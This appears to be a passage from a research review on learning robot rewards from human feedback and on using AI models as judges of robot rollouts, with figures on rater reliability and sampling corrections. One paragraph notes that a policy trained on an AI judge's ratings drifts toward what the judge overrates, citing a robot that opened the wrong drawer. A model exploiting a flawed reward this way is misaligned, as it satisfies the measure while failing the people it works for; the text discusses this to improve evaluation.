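In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) compared two ways of teaching a robot to serve a drink. People either chose between two trajectories, with "about equal" as a third option, or used a slider to show how strongly they preferred one. After ten answers, the program picked the trajectory with the highest learned reward from a set of 120. The person then rated that trajectory on a five-point scale for how well it fitted their preferences. Eighteen people took part in one experiment and 14 in another.

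Rewards learned from the slider predicted people's answers to new questions significantly better (p < 0.001), but people didn't rate the resulting trajectories significantly higher. When the program chose its questions at random, the slider's trajectories had slightly lower ratings. With only 120 trajectories available, a more accurate reward will often lead to the same one, or one that is about as good. These results are direct evidence that a reward can predict answers better without producing behaviour that people rate higher, at least in a simple task with few participants.

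In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), people taught a robot by physically guiding it. After watching its final behaviour, they rated the paper's new method a better learner than three alternatives. Some of the alternatives took more than 15 minutes to learn, compared with about 10 for the new method, and the wait may have affected the ratings.

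People can apply detailed criteria quite reliably when the questions are concrete. The TRI LBM Team had evaluators answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot had dropped the apple. Other people then checked about 27% of nearly 2,700 rollouts. They disagreed with the recorded success in 2.3% of cases and with the answers to all the questions in 6.3%. Similar questions might help a teacher who finds it hard to separate "neutral" from "good", as long as the original ratings used them too.

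### AI models as judges

Current AI models could rate far more rollouts than a person has time for. Chen tested several of them on 268 attempts by one type of robot arm. GPT-6 Astra, which saw four frames of each attempt, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 93%. On 135 clips from public datasets, Claude Opus 5.5 was right 94% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 93%. *OSCAR* (2026) used a different set of 100 clips, and GPT-5, an older model, matched the human label for 78 of them.

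However, the 135 clips were the easy ones, left after a person looked at 200 and couldn't tell in 65 whether the robot had succeeded. Accuracy can also fall in unfamiliar settings. Chen's own model had a balanced accuracy of 95% on the familiar robot arm but 78% on robots and labs missing from its robot training data.

Rating on a longer scale is harder than telling success from failure. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a way to get better scores from an existing model by using continuous values and evaluating each video eight times. This reduced the average error of RoboReward 8B on a five-point scale from 1.11 to 0.72. Lee and colleagues had reported an error of 0.67 for the same model on the same benchmark without this technique, so the two evaluations must differ in some way, and the improvement is more informative here than the final error.

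Comparing AI models with each other can't replace comparing them with the teacher, because two models can agree by making the same mistakes. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) had three models rate robot trajectories, calculated Cohen's kappa for each pair, and chose the two that agreed most as judges.

Even an accurate AI judge is poor at measuring rare failures. Suppose 2% of the table robot's rollouts are bad, and the judge correctly classifies 93% of the bad rollouts and 93% of the others. It will label 8.7% of all rollouts "bad", and about four out of five of those labels will be false alarms.

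The model would be more useful as a filter. From 1,000 rollouts, it would select about 87, which the teacher could rate in a few minutes. The teacher could also rate a random sample of the rest to see what the model had missed.

These accuracy figures also come from robots whose training did not use the AI judge's ratings. A policy trained on those ratings will tend towards whatever the judge overrates, as the robot that opened the wrong drawer did, so the judge is most likely to be wrong on that policy's rollouts. Researchers should therefore measure the judge's accuracy again on those rollouts, using ratings from a person.

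If the teacher was an AI model, the re-rating test takes very little effort. The model doesn't get tired, and if it sees each clip in a separate query, earlier clips can't affect its ratings. The test still needs repeated clips, because Luu and colleagues saw Gemini give different labels to identical segments. The researchers also need to use the same model version, prompt and kind of image as in the original ratings, so they can't run the test if the developer has withdrawn that version.

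### Ratings that online methods already have

If a program collects ratings during training, the last ones already give some information about the final policy, because the teacher is rating recent behaviour. The teacher also gives these ratings before the program fits the reward to them, so the rated behaviour can't be the result of exploiting the updated reward.

Only about half of R4's segments are random, while the others are those with the highest predicted return in their trajectories. Suppose the last five sessions produced 50 ratings, 25 for each kind of segment, and the teacher called 20 of the highest-return segments "good" but only 14 of the random ones. The share of good ratings would be 68% overall but 56% for the random segments. We should use only the random segments, because the highest-return segment is one of 951 possible 50-step segments in a 1,000-step episode and represents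 almost none of the others.

A smaller correction remains. R4 takes a third of its trajectories from the 30% with the highest predicted returns. If 6 of the 8 random segments from that group were "good", and 8 of the 17 from the rest, the corrected share is

$$0.3\times\tfrac{6}{8}+0.7\times\tfrac{8}{17}=0.55$$

With 25 ratings, the 95% interval runs from roughly 37% to 73%, so the uncertainty is much larger than this correction. R4 also collects feedback less often late in training, so five sessions may include ratings of many past versions of the policy.

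Other ways of choosing segments make the correction harder. Luu and colleagues drew each session's 50 MetaWorld segments from the whole replay buffer, and training lasted a million steps. If the buffer kept everything, only two or three segments in the last session came from the final 50,000 steps. In their simulated experiments, White and colleagues chose the segments on which their reward networks disagreed most. Segments on which the networks agreed had no chance of selection, so no weighting can correct for their absence.

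A researcher can avoid most of these problems by drawing the last session's segments at random from the current policy's rollouts and mixing in some old clips. That session then serves as a small re-rating test, as long as the researcher doesn't train the policy further.
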